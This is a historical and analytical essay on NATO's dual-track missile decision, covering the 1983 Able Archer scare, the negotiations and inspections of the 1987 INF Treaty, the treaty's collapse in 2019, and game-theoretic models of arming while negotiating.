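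Some other Soviet measures are easier to attribute to NATO's deployment, because Moscow announced them as responses to it. On 24 November 1983 Moscow ended a 20-month moratorium on new SS-20s facing NATO, and in December it began sending submarines armed with cruise missiles to the American coast. The analysts of 1984 thought these measures were real reactions to the deployment, but not signs that Moscow expected a war.

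The dispute over the missiles also made Soviet fear harder to recognize. Soviet leaders had spent four years trying to turn Western Europeans against the deployment, so they had a reason to sound frightened. American officials knew this and discounted Soviet expressions of fear. When the British ambassador raised the danger of Able Archer with the State Department, some Americans suspected that the British government was trying to delay the missiles and get Reagan to tone down his rhetoric.

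### Whether the scare moved Reagan toward talks

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them, "without being in any way soft on them", that it had no such intention. He was also discussing new channels to Moscow with his secretary of state, George Shultz. In January 1984 he gave a speech calling for better relations. In June, after reading a CIA memorandum that listed Soviet military measures, he called the events "really scary".

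Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, denied that the scare had changed policy. In a December 1988 conversation, recorded in a memorandum among the 15 removed pages, he recalled that Reagan had always planned to rebuild American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. By his account, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that "we could not let bother us" or faking fear, which was even more reason to ignore them. The National Security Archive points out that the diary contradicts this. McFarlane was speaking five years after the scare and had some reason to present the change as part of a plan.

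Reagan's diary entry of 18 November is good evidence that he was thinking about the Soviets' fear, but it does not mention Able Archer. He can hardly have had a full picture of the alert by then, because his daily intelligence briefings did not mention the Soviet response during the exercise, and the report about the 4th Air Army came two weeks after the entry. He also had other reasons to think about nuclear war. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". The reaction to the CIA memorandum came five months after the January speech, so it cannot have caused the speech.

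Soviet alarm in general therefore probably strengthened an intention Reagan already had. In Torigian (2021), *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, the political scientist Joseph Torigian argues that Reagan's belief in a scare mattered whether or not it was correct. If so, the arming track helped the negotiating track in a way nobody had planned, by making Reagan worry about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. It would be a poor method to rely on, since it worked only because nothing went wrong first.

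### Why a near miss is hard to price

Perroots asked in his memorandum what might have happened if American commanders had put their forces on alert. He had learned from Gordievsky that KGB analysts expected a Western attack to come from the stage of alert NATO was simulating that week. A real American alert then might have looked like the attack they had predicted. But for war to follow, Soviet commanders would have had to misread the alert, persuade a sick leader and his colleagues, and get an order to fire. Nobody has the data to estimate the chance of any of these steps.

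The harmless outcome is weak evidence about the danger, because it was likely whether the chance of war was one in ten or one in a million. Torigian distinguishes between the kindling, or general state of tension, and the match. Able Archer may have been a weak match, since Soviet observers saw a similar exercise every year. If so, its failure to start a war is weak evidence of what a stronger provocation would have done that autumn. Any estimate of the deployment's expected harm has to include this unknown chance of a catastrophe.

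To help analysts be useful without knowing the true probability, the board proposed that they set out each serious interpretation of the evidence and weigh both how likely it was to be correct and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984, analysts could reasonably have thought that Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still have warned that ignoring real fear would be far more dangerous than taking false fear seriously. Some of the precautions were also easy to take. Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, when Soviet forces were on their guard anyway and the absence of flying was easy to explain.

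Neither track of NATO's policy was designed to produce such a warning. The committees that planned the missiles considered range, numbers, targets and allied opinion. The negotiators were arguing over how many missiles each side could keep, so a Soviet complaint about the Pershing II's speed sounded like another argument against deploying it. The American warning system was built to detect preparations for an attack, and it did even that badly, registering its first warning sign only after Soviet aircraft had been grounded for a week.

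Some officials began to ask how American exercises looked to the Soviets. By the spring of 1984, some people in the government thought it wise to notify the Soviet Union of nuclear exercises in advance. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defense secretary, warned that a worldwide exercise called Night Train 84 could show strength of purpose but might also look like an intent to use nuclear weapons.

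## How the missile talks ended in the 1987 INF Treaty, and why

In November 1983, Reagan began to worry that Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Soon afterwards, on 23 November, Soviet negotiators left the Geneva talks, the main forum for discussing the missiles that alarmed Moscow, and set no date for returning. Four years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished the missiles. Supporters of the dual-track decision often cite the treaty as proof that arming while negotiating works, but whether it supports that claim depends on why Moscow agreed to it.

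### The zero option and the walk in the woods

Reagan announced the American position on 18 November 1981, shortly before full negotiations opened. He offered to cancel NATO's new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. NATO had left this "zero option" vaguely open in 1979. Moscow would have had to scrap hundreds of missiles in exchange for the cancellation of American missiles that had not yet reached Europe. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), a collection of historians' essays, reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Pentagon hard-liners liked the proposal, while some officials more sympathetic to arms control opposed it. The proposal's drafters thought Moscow had almost no chance of accepting.

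The British government privately disliked the zero option because it wanted the new missiles whether or not the SS-20s remained. Oliver Barton writes in Gassert and colleagues' volume that arms control was "the price, not the prize" for Britain. British officials still supported Reagan's offer in public, partly because they relied on Washington to keep Britain's own nuclear weapons out of the talks.

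In January 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed limiting each side to 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe. Moscow also wanted British and French weapons to count toward the Western total, which would have left little room for new American missiles.

That July the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise of their own during a walk in the woods. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, with 300 slow cruise missiles on the American launchers and SS-20s carrying 225 warheads on the Soviet ones. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would keep no more than 90 SS-20s in Asia. Kieninger, in a study of Secretary of State George Shultz, attributes the plan's failure to Moscow, which rejected it in September. But Reagan and Weinberger did not want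 it either, because the United States would have lost its fast missile while the Soviet Union kept one.

In March 1983 Reagan offered an interim agreement that would allow each side the same number of warheads, anywhere from 50 to 450, with zero still the goal. The Soviet Union rejected that too.

### Mass protest and the Soviet walkout

Soviet leaders had some reason to wait, because Western voters might stop the missiles for them. In October 1981 about 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn. Women set up a protest camp outside Greenham Common, a British base due to receive cruise missiles. In the United States, a large movement called for both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals. Protest in West Germany peaked in October 1983, when more than a million people took part in a week of demonstrations.

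Gassert explains in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that the protesters rejected flexible response because they thought it lowered the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Most people did not follow the details of NATO strategy, but they understood that shorter-range missiles would explode in one of the two Germanys. A popular saying was "the shorter the missiles, the deader the Germans".

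Schmidt's Social Democrats turned against the missiles he had helped bring about, and he lost office in October 1982 when his coalition partner changed sides. His successor, the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl, promised Reagan that he would deploy the missiles "even if I have to do it all by myself". Kohl won an election in March 1983, and on 22 November the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, approved deployment by 286 votes to 226. The Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks the next day, and in December it also left the separate talks on long-range weapons.

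The superpowers held no talks on nuclear missiles for more than fifteen months. In January 1985 they agreed to start again, and new negotiations on long-range, medium-range and space weapons opened that March, just as Gorbachev came to power.

### Gorbachev's abolition plan and Reykjavik

In January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The superpowers would first halve their long-range arsenals and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would join, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their short-range weapons and stop testing. From 1995, they would destroy whatever weapons remained.

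Savranskaya and Blanton trace the plan to Marshal Sergei Akhromeev of the General Staff, not to Gorbachev's reformist advisers. Akhromeev had a small group draft it in secret and held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985. The drafters doubted that Washington would accept. If it did, NATO would lose the Pershing II and the Soviet Union would keep its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev's spokesman later said that Gorbachev also saw the plan as a way to "trap" his own generals into supporting deep cuts.

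Gorbachev always believed that the West had dismissed the plan as propaganda, but Reagan took it seriously. "We'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down," Reagan wrote in his diary. Shultz told skeptical officials that the president thought abolition was "a hell of a good idea". Most of the allies and much of Reagan's government opposed it, and Reagan's formal reply in February took up only the medium-range missiles.

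At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev agreed to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, cut those in Asia, and leave British and French weapons out of the deal. But he offered this only as part of a package that included limits on SDI, Reagan's missile defense program. Reagan refused the limits, and the summit ended without an agreement.

### The concessions of 1987

In early February 1987, prominent Americans including Henry Kissinger and Harold Brown visited Moscow. Some of them told Akhromeev that the talks could not advance while he insisted on the package. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him in a memorandum to separate the medium-range missiles from the rest. The Politburo agreed the next day. According to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, a record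 of the meeting, Gorbachev warned that the Geneva talks were "coming to a dead end". Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted this would be "a step backwards".

By then Gorbachev was also less afraid of SDI. Soviet scientists had told him it would not work, at least in the foreseeable future.

When Shultz came to Moscow in April, he also asked for limits on shorter-range missiles, including the new SS-23, which Soviet officials said could fly only 400 kilometers. He argued that if the Soviet Union kept such missiles, the United States must have the right to match them. Gorbachev agreed to give them up. To do so, he and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze kept Akhromeev out of the room until they had finished discussing it. Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". In late May a West German teenager landed a small plane beside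 Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

The generals' case was weaker than it looked. According to papers for a meeting of senior Soviet officials in October 1987, a modified SS-23 could actually fly up to 600 kilometers, within the range the treaty would ban. The papers' drafters recommended not telling the Americans this.

One obstacle was West Germany's 72 aging Pershing IA missiles. The United States held their warheads, and Kohl had insisted that the missiles were not part of the negotiations. On 26 August he announced that West Germany would scrap them once the superpowers had carried out their own agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

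### What the treaty destroyed and how inspectors checked

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, anywhere in the world. Weinberger wanted to keep some with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles:

| Range | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
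| 1,000–5,500 km | 889 (654 SS-20s, 149 SS-4s, 6 SS-5s, 80 cruise missiles) | 677 (234 Pershing IIs, 443 cruise missiles) |
| 500–1,000 km | 957 (718 SS-12s, 239 SS-23s) | 169 (Pershing IAs) |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

*Milestones*, a State Department history, calls the INF Treaty the first to require the destruction of existing weapons, though the Biological Weapons Convention had already formally required this. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty made up only 3 to 4 percent of the world's nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and each side could remove its warheads before destroying the missiles. In 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that the United States was turning Pershing II warheads into bombs.

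In the early 1960s Khrushchev had refused to accept more than three inspections a year. Gorbachev's negotiators offered more openness than the United States was prepared to accept on its own territory. Wolfgang Richter describes the resulting system in Gassert and colleagues' volume:

- **Data exchange:** Each side listed the number and location of its missiles, launchers and support equipment. The Soviet list covered 133 sites and the American one 34, some of them in allied countries. Inspectors visited these sites in the first months to check the figures.
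- **Destruction:** Inspectors watched crews burn, crush, cut up or explode the missiles. In the first six months each side could also get rid of up to 100 by launching them without warheads.
- **Short-notice visits:** For thirteen years, each side could inspect listed bases and former bases, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but did not name the site until it was in the country. The hosts then had an hour to stop missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there.

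Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Inspections of declared sites were strict, but inspectors had no right to search anywhere else.

### The case for deployment

Kieninger argues that NATO had to build up its missiles before it could get a treaty. Moscow would not give up the SS-20 without getting something in return, and deployment gave NATO something to trade. If he is right, Soviet offers should have improved after the deployment, and Soviet records should show that leaders were willing to make concessions to get rid of the Pershing II.

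The records give this considerable support. Before November 1983, Soviet negotiators always tried to keep a force of SS-20s in Europe, but by October 1986 they had agreed to give up all of them. Even Savranskaya and Blanton, who mostly credit new thinking in Moscow, write that the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed the missiles with the shortest flight times. NATO put the Pershing II's flight time at 15 to 20 minutes. West German diplomats discovered that the missile had seemed so fast partly because Soviet forces could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes, which left their leaders very little time to react.

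The stalemate of 1983 to 1985 is harder to explain this way. The deployment first brought negotiations to a stop, and the concessions that produced a treaty came about three years later. Defenders of the deployment can answer that Soviet leaders needed time to accept that their campaign against the missiles had failed. They can also note that Moscow agreed to resume talks two months before Gorbachev took office. But if the theory is consistent with a delay of any length, the timing is not evidence for it.

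Yakovlev's memorandum of February 1987 also fits poorly with the view that the deployment led to the treaty. The National Security Archive (2019) finds it surprising that Yakovlev did not argue from Soviet security. He wrote mainly about American politics. He argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that Moscow needed to act soon if it wanted any agreement before he left office. Yakovlev was also worried about European opinion, because the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing. But the memorandum is weaker evidence against the deployment's role than it seems, because Gorbachev had already accepted the exchange of missiles at Reykjavik and Yakovlev was writing about when and how to complete it.

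### The case for Gorbachev and new thinking

Three Soviet leaders faced the Pershing II, but only Gorbachev agreed to give up the SS-20 in exchange for its elimination. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the agreement depended on Gorbachev, who thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy and endangering everyone. They cite Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador to Washington, who wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" by making Moscow less willing to compromise. If they are right, we would expect Soviet policy to have changed with the leadership rather than with the number of American missiles, and Gorbachev to have made concessions that American weapons did not force on him.

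The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but much of the difference follows from the zero option itself, because when both sides agree to keep nothing, the side with more has to destroy more. The shorter-range missiles are better evidence of Soviet generosity. The Soviet Union gave up 957 of them, of which it had deployed 387, while the United States gave up 169, all of them in storage. Shultz's threat to match the Soviet missiles gave Gorbachev some reason to agree, and the 1983 deployment had made such threats more believable. Even so, it is hard to imagine Brezhnev or Andropov overruling the generals to give up a new missile for which the United States had no equivalent.

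The claim that pressure delayed the treaty has less support. To establish it, historians would need records from before 1985 showing that Soviet leaders were ready to scrap the SS-20s but held back because of American hostility. No such records have appeared, although the General Staff's archives are still closed. The leaders of those years were also too old and ill to change much. Akhromeev's authorship of the 1986 plan also fits the claim poorly, because he was no radical and one of his aims was to remove the Pershing II.

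### The case for trust

Greiner writes that "arms control and disarmament are above all matters of trust" and believes the missiles would never have left Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. If Greiner is right, the record should show each leader sounding less suspicious in private as the treaty approached and accepting some risk without demanding proof.

Gorbachev changed his mind about Reagan after their first meeting. He decided that the president represented American voters, not just the arms industry, and really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. This probably made it easier for Gorbachev to stop treating SDI as preparation for an attack.

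But Gorbachev did not sound very trusting in 1987. After Shultz's visit in April, he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and that Shultz was interested only in extracting concessions. In October he complained to Shultz that the Americans were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us", according to the National Security Archive. That same month, Soviet officials were discussing whether to conceal the range of the SS-23. Inspectors also had to watch missiles being destroyed, which would have been unnecessary if the two governments had fully trusted each other.

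The inspections may have created trust as much as they depended on it. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow at the time, said the Soviet offer on verification became a symbol of the new relationship. If he was right, trust grew during the negotiations and helped the two sides finish them, but it was not why Gorbachev first accepted zero missiles.

### The case for protest and allied politics

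The Dutch and West German governments had wanted NATO to mention the zero option in 1979, well before Reagan adopted it. This suggests that public opinion set the terms on which the superpowers later agreed. If it did, we would expect officials to have worried about voters when they chose their negotiating positions, and allied leaders who disliked the zero option to have felt unable to reject it.

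There is good evidence for both. In early 1981 the British Foreign Office considered talks politically essential to deployment, above all in West Germany. In February 1987 Britain's foreign secretary told his West German counterpart that he had reservations about the zero option but could not reject it while the dual-track decision stood. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher also disliked the proposal to include shorter-range missiles in the agreement, but she endorsed it in May, a month before an election.

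Gassert makes a similar argument about Kohl's decision to give up the Pershing IA. In September 1983, 53 percent of West Germans polled said they felt anxious about threats from the East. Four years later, 63 percent saw no such threat. By May 1987 only 18 percent thought nuclear weapons were still necessary to deter the Soviet Union, and a majority in parliament favored abolishing both classes of missile. Kohl had other reasons too. His coalition partner and his allies were pressing him, and he wanted Moscow to let the East German leader, Erich Honecker, visit Bonn.

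Whether the peace movement caused this change in opinion is less clear. Its marches were shrinking by 1987, and some historians think Gorbachev's popularity did more to shift opinion. Reagan also had his own reasons for wanting to abolish nuclear weapons. Protest is a poor explanation for the Soviet concessions. In 1983 it may even have delayed a settlement by giving Moscow hope that NATO would back down.

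Protest and allied politics help explain why the two sides settled on zero rather than a number like Nitze's 75 launchers. NATO's deployment gave Moscow a strong reason to want zero, but Gorbachev best explains why Moscow accepted it in 1986 and 1987 and conceded so much else. He might have reduced the SS-20 force even if NATO had deployed no missiles, just as he later cut Soviet troops in Europe without waiting for NATO to do the same. Under a different Soviet leader, both sides could easily have kept their missiles into the 1990s. NATO's planners could not have known in 1979 that someone like Gorbachev would come to power.

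### Arms control as a way to gain an advantage

The START talks on long-range weapons ran alongside the missile talks and led to a treaty in 1991. Many historians have praised that treaty for making the nuclear balance more stable. *Negotiating Primacy*, a recent article, argues instead that the United States used START to shift the balance in its own favor.

The dispute is about what "strategic stability" means. In 1961 the American theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined stability as a situation in which both sides have more reason not to start a war than to start one. Each side needs weapons that could survive an attack, so that neither gains by striking first. This implies limits on accurate weapons and missile defenses, whoever owns them.

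Reagan's negotiators applied the idea mostly to Soviet weapons. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles. The United States had only 24 percent of its warheads on land-based missiles and half on submarines. In May 1982 Reagan proposed that both sides cut their missile warheads by at least a third, to equal numbers, and keep no more than half of them on land. Although the rule was the same for both countries, it would have required the Soviet Union to rebuild its forces. Reagan left bombers and cruise missiles, where the United States was strong, for a later phase. His officials also described new, more accurate American missiles as stabilizing. Soviet negotiators asked for a ban on long-range cruise missiles and limits on SDI. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the treaty of 1991 came much closer to the American position.

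Public opinion also mattered, and the negotiating track helped secure funding for the arming track. In April 1982, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal to "put you on the side of the Angels" and to get his defense budget through Congress.

The American arguments may still have been sincere. Reagan told his advisers that fast land-based missiles worried him most because bombers took twelve hours to arrive, and a president who cared only about stability might have said the same. But the weapons he considered most dangerous were mostly Soviet, which was convenient for the United States. The INF Treaty also left out missiles at sea, which American negotiators did not want to limit. Akhromeev had hoped for a similar advantage when he drafted a plan that would have left Soviet conventional forces the strongest in Europe. A rival offered arms control therefore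 has reason to ask which weapons the offer leaves out.

### How the treaty ended

The right to inspect expired in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which NATO calls the SSC-8, and in 2017 Russia began to deploy it. Russian officials said its range was just under 500 kilometers and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile defense launchers in Romania that they said could also fire cruise missiles. Until the autumn of 2018, Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, would say only that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment", but that December NATO's foreign ministers formally concluded that the missile broke the treaty. The dispute resembled the one over the SS-23, but neither side could now send inspectors to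 help settle it.

President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty. His administration gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

China was another reason for leaving the treaty. It had never been a party and had built a large force of the missiles banned for the United States and Russia. In 1987 few people in Washington had considered this urgent, although some Soviet officers were uneasy about leaving East Asia out. By 2018 officials in both countries thought the treaty limited their ability to counter China. Germany and others suggested bringing China in, but Chinese officials refused. Most of China's land-based missiles fell within the banned ranges, so joining on the 1987 terms would have been a far greater sacrifice for China than for anyone else.

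## When theory says a state should arm and negotiate at once

The historical record alone cannot settle whether NATO chose well in 1979, because nobody can observe how the 1980s would have gone without the Pershing II. A theoretical model can help with the narrower question of what a government should do, given its beliefs about its rival, and which of those beliefs most affect the choice.

### A worked example

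Suppose a government thinks its rival would keep an arms control deal with probability p, and would otherwise cheat or stall in the talks while it builds weapons. The government can negotiate, arm, or do both. The payoffs below are made-up numbers in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Rival would keep a deal | Rival would not | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate only | +10 | −20 | 30p − 20 |
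| Arm only | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Both | +6 | −5 | 11p − 5 |

Negotiating alone gives a state the best result with a rival willing to make a deal and the worst with a deceptive one. Arming alone costs the same with either rival. A state that does both gains less from a deal than if it had only negotiated, because it has also paid for weapons. Against a deceptive rival, it does slightly worse than if it had only armed, because it wasted effort on talks.

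The last column weights each outcome by its probability. Doing both beats arming alone when 11p − 5 > −4, or p > 1/11 (about 0.09). It beats negotiating alone when 11p − 5 > 30p − 20, or p < 15/19 (about 0.79). The range is wide because trusting a deceiver while unarmed is far worse than hedging against one. A government with only a vague idea of its rival's intentions could therefore choose the hedge with some confidence.

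But this assumes that arming is safe, which the Soviet alarm of 1983 gives reason to doubt. Suppose arming brings a 1 percent chance of a disaster, such as an accidental war, with a loss of 500. This lowers the expected payoff of both policies that involve arming by 5. Doing both still beats arming alone when p is above 0.09, since both policies carry the same added risk, but it now beats negotiating alone only when p is below about 0.53. If the chance of disaster were 0.1 percent, that upper limit would be 0.76. If it were 2.7 percent, doing both would never be the best policy.

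Suppose there is no chance of disaster, but arming scares off a willing rival half the time, leaving the government with the arm-only payoff of −4. Doing both with a willing rival then yields the average of +6 and −4, which is +1. Doing both is the best policy only for p between about 0.17 and 0.63. If the 1 percent chance of disaster is restored, the range shrinks to between 0.17 and 0.42.

Arming could also have the opposite effect, as supporters of the 1979 decision believe it did. If arming won over one unwilling rival in ten, arming and negotiating at once would beat arming alone at every value of p.

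The example simplifies the decision in several ways. The government chooses only once, whereas real governments watch what happens and adjust. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyze repeated encounters and find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can lead to lasting conflict. The example also fixes the value of a deal in advance. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the shared benefits of a deal compete with each side's wish for the best possible terms. The example omits allies, although West Germany's need for reassurance made arming and negotiating at once attractive to NATO at almost any value of p. Finally, it treats all arming as alike, although some weapons frighten a rival much more than others.

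### Arms control as part of strategy

Around 1960 several American and British thinkers stopped treating arms control as a step toward disarmament. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated it as part of military strategy, in which potential enemies cooperate to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less expensive to prepare for. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) explains that enemies would do this because both are safer if each gives up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack. "This common interest does not depend on trust and good faith," Schelling wrote. He compared such arrangements to those of ancient despots who hated each other but exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass.

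A hostile rival may still keep a deal that suits it, so p depends on the deal as well as on the rival's character.

Schelling also denied that fewer weapons were always safer. Two enemies might sensibly agree to build more missiles that could survive an attack. Arms control could even cost more money than it saved. On this view, arming and negotiating can serve the same purpose, and the risk of disaster depends partly on which weapons a government builds. NATO's planners gave up some of this safety when they chose visible land-based missiles over submarines.

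Schelling admitted that his approach was hard to apply. Experts would disagree about which weapons were dangerous, and their conclusions could quickly go out of date. A satellite that one side welcomed as a source of warning might turn out a year later to help an attacker find targets. Schelling was also too hopeful about informal restraint. He thought the unwritten halt to nuclear testing then in force might last because each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too, but the Soviet Union resumed testing the following year.

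In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) rejects the idea of a common interest. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and so do not want stability as Americans define it. In the worked example, he would put p close to zero and only arm. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces such disagreements to different theories of war. People who think certain weapons cause war want agreements that limit those weapons on both sides, while people who blame certain states want agreements that leave those states weaker.

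Trachtenberg's conclusion is too strong. A government can want to change the world order and still want to avoid an accidental nuclear war. American intelligence agencies thought Soviet leaders had never accepted mutual assured destruction, yet those leaders signed the ABM Treaty, which was based on it, and largely kept to its limits.

### Signals that a deceiver would not send

A government can also try to learn p from what its rival does. Friendly words are little help, because a deceiver can use them too. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) studies costly signals, which are actions that a deceiver would be unwilling to imitate. Its central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate.

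*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a simple version of his model. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, first over something minor and then over something important. A willing player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A deceiver has the same payoffs except that it gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 for mutual cooperation. Neither player knows which kind it faces.

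A deceiver always loses something by cooperating in the first round, because it either passes up a chance to exploit a willing partner or lets another deceiver exploit it. In return, it gets a chance to cheat a trusting partner in the second round, when more is at stake. If too little is at stake in the first round, the deceiver will accept this loss, so its cooperation is not evidence of good faith. But even a willing player will be afraid to cooperate if the first round matters too much.

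Between those extremes, only willing players cooperate. Kydd concludes that this middle range exists however little the two sides trust each other. With these payoffs, if each side thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is willing, the first round must be worth between two-thirds and two times as much as the second. If they put the chance at one in ten, it must be worth between a fifth and a quarter as much. The range narrows as trust falls, and a real government would have to find it without knowing the other side's payoffs.

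Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar or two a round. Signals separated the two kinds of player better when more money was at stake in the first round. When that round was worth a fifth of the second, willing players sent less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals. When it was worth twice as much as the second, they sent nearly 85 percent. But players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When trust was low, pairs of willing players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with first-round stakes in the middle of the range. Students playing for such small sums are a weak guide to heads of government. However, the experimenters had chosen conditions that favored cooperation, and officials who risk their country's safety may well be more suspicious than the students were.

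The model helps explain which Cold War gestures reassured the other side. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so a government that planned to cheat could sign it as easily as an honest one. NATO also gave up little when it promised in 1979 to withdraw 1,000 outdated warheads. In a later book, Kydd argued that Gorbachev won American trust only by making large concessions, such as withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe.

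It also identifies a drawback of hedging that the worked example omits. An aggressive government would be happy to both build missiles and offer talks, so a rival learns little from seeing a government do so. To look trustworthy, a hedging government has to give up something an aggressor would want to keep, while keeping enough to defend itself. Giving up the Pershing II but keeping the slower cruise missiles, as Nitze was ready to do in 1982, might have had this effect.

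### Inspections that reassure and expose

With good enough inspections, a government does not need to know its rival's intentions, because even a hostile rival will keep a deal if it expects inspectors to catch it cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a trade-off between transparency and security keeps states from simply agreeing to enough inspection.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the first state will keep a deal if

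[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal instead of an arms race or war, and all of that saving can go to the first state as a reward for complying. G is what that state gains if the program succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. More intrusive inspections raise τ and make cheating less attractive.

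But inspectors may also learn where a country keeps its forces, how well its weapons work or how few it has, all of which would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race. If it learns enough, the monitoring state would gain more by using this knowledge than by keeping the deal, and it cannot credibly promise not to use it. The inspected state therefore sets an upper limit on τ. If that limit is lower than the minimum the other side needs, they cannot reach a deal, although both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

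In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however great the temptation to cheat. The main obstacle is therefore that inspections would also reveal other secrets kept near the weapon. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed inspectors even after he had suspended the programs, and American officials took this as proof that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships because spies could see them under construction, but they could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which needed inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how little it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

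The INF talks show how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The Reagan administration first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them at American sites. The final arrangement protected more secrets. At the one Soviet factory that American inspectors monitored permanently, for example, they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles. Mark Daley, a Canadian computer scientist, considers the same trade-off for AI data centers in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

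Coe and Vaynman's account of the Soviet side is less convincing as a test of the theory. They report that Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less dangerous because they decided their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. But Gorbachev wanted an agreement and was already overruling those generals. He may have judged the risk to be small because he wanted a deal, in which case that judgment was not an independent cause of the deal.

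### What makes a bargaining chip believable

A government that uses a weapon as a bargaining chip threatens to deploy it if there is no deal and promises to give it up if there is one. For a rival to believe both, the government must prefer a deal to the weapon, and the weapon to having neither. If the weapon is too unpopular at home, the rival can wait for the government to cancel it. If the weapon is too useful, the rival has no reason to make an offer, because it expects the government to keep the weapon anyway.

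*The Art of Commitment*, by Schelling, argues that a country has to work to make credible the threats it might prefer not to carry out. When the threat is to deploy a weapon meant as a bargaining chip, this work can undermine the promise to trade the weapon away. Money, military plans and agreements with host countries make deployment more believable, but they also create supporters who will resist a trade. A weapon's value can also change during the talks, as it did when the long-range cruise missile became too valuable to trade.

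NATO had this problem in 1979, when it said it might deploy no missiles although its secret papers held that it needed them regardless. Soviet leaders also had reason to doubt the threat to deploy. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025) quotes an American official who worked on the talks and recalled that the Soviets "thought that as an Alliance we wouldn't be able to pull it off". Deployment removed that doubt, and Reagan's public offer of the zero option made the promise to forgo the missiles easier to believe.

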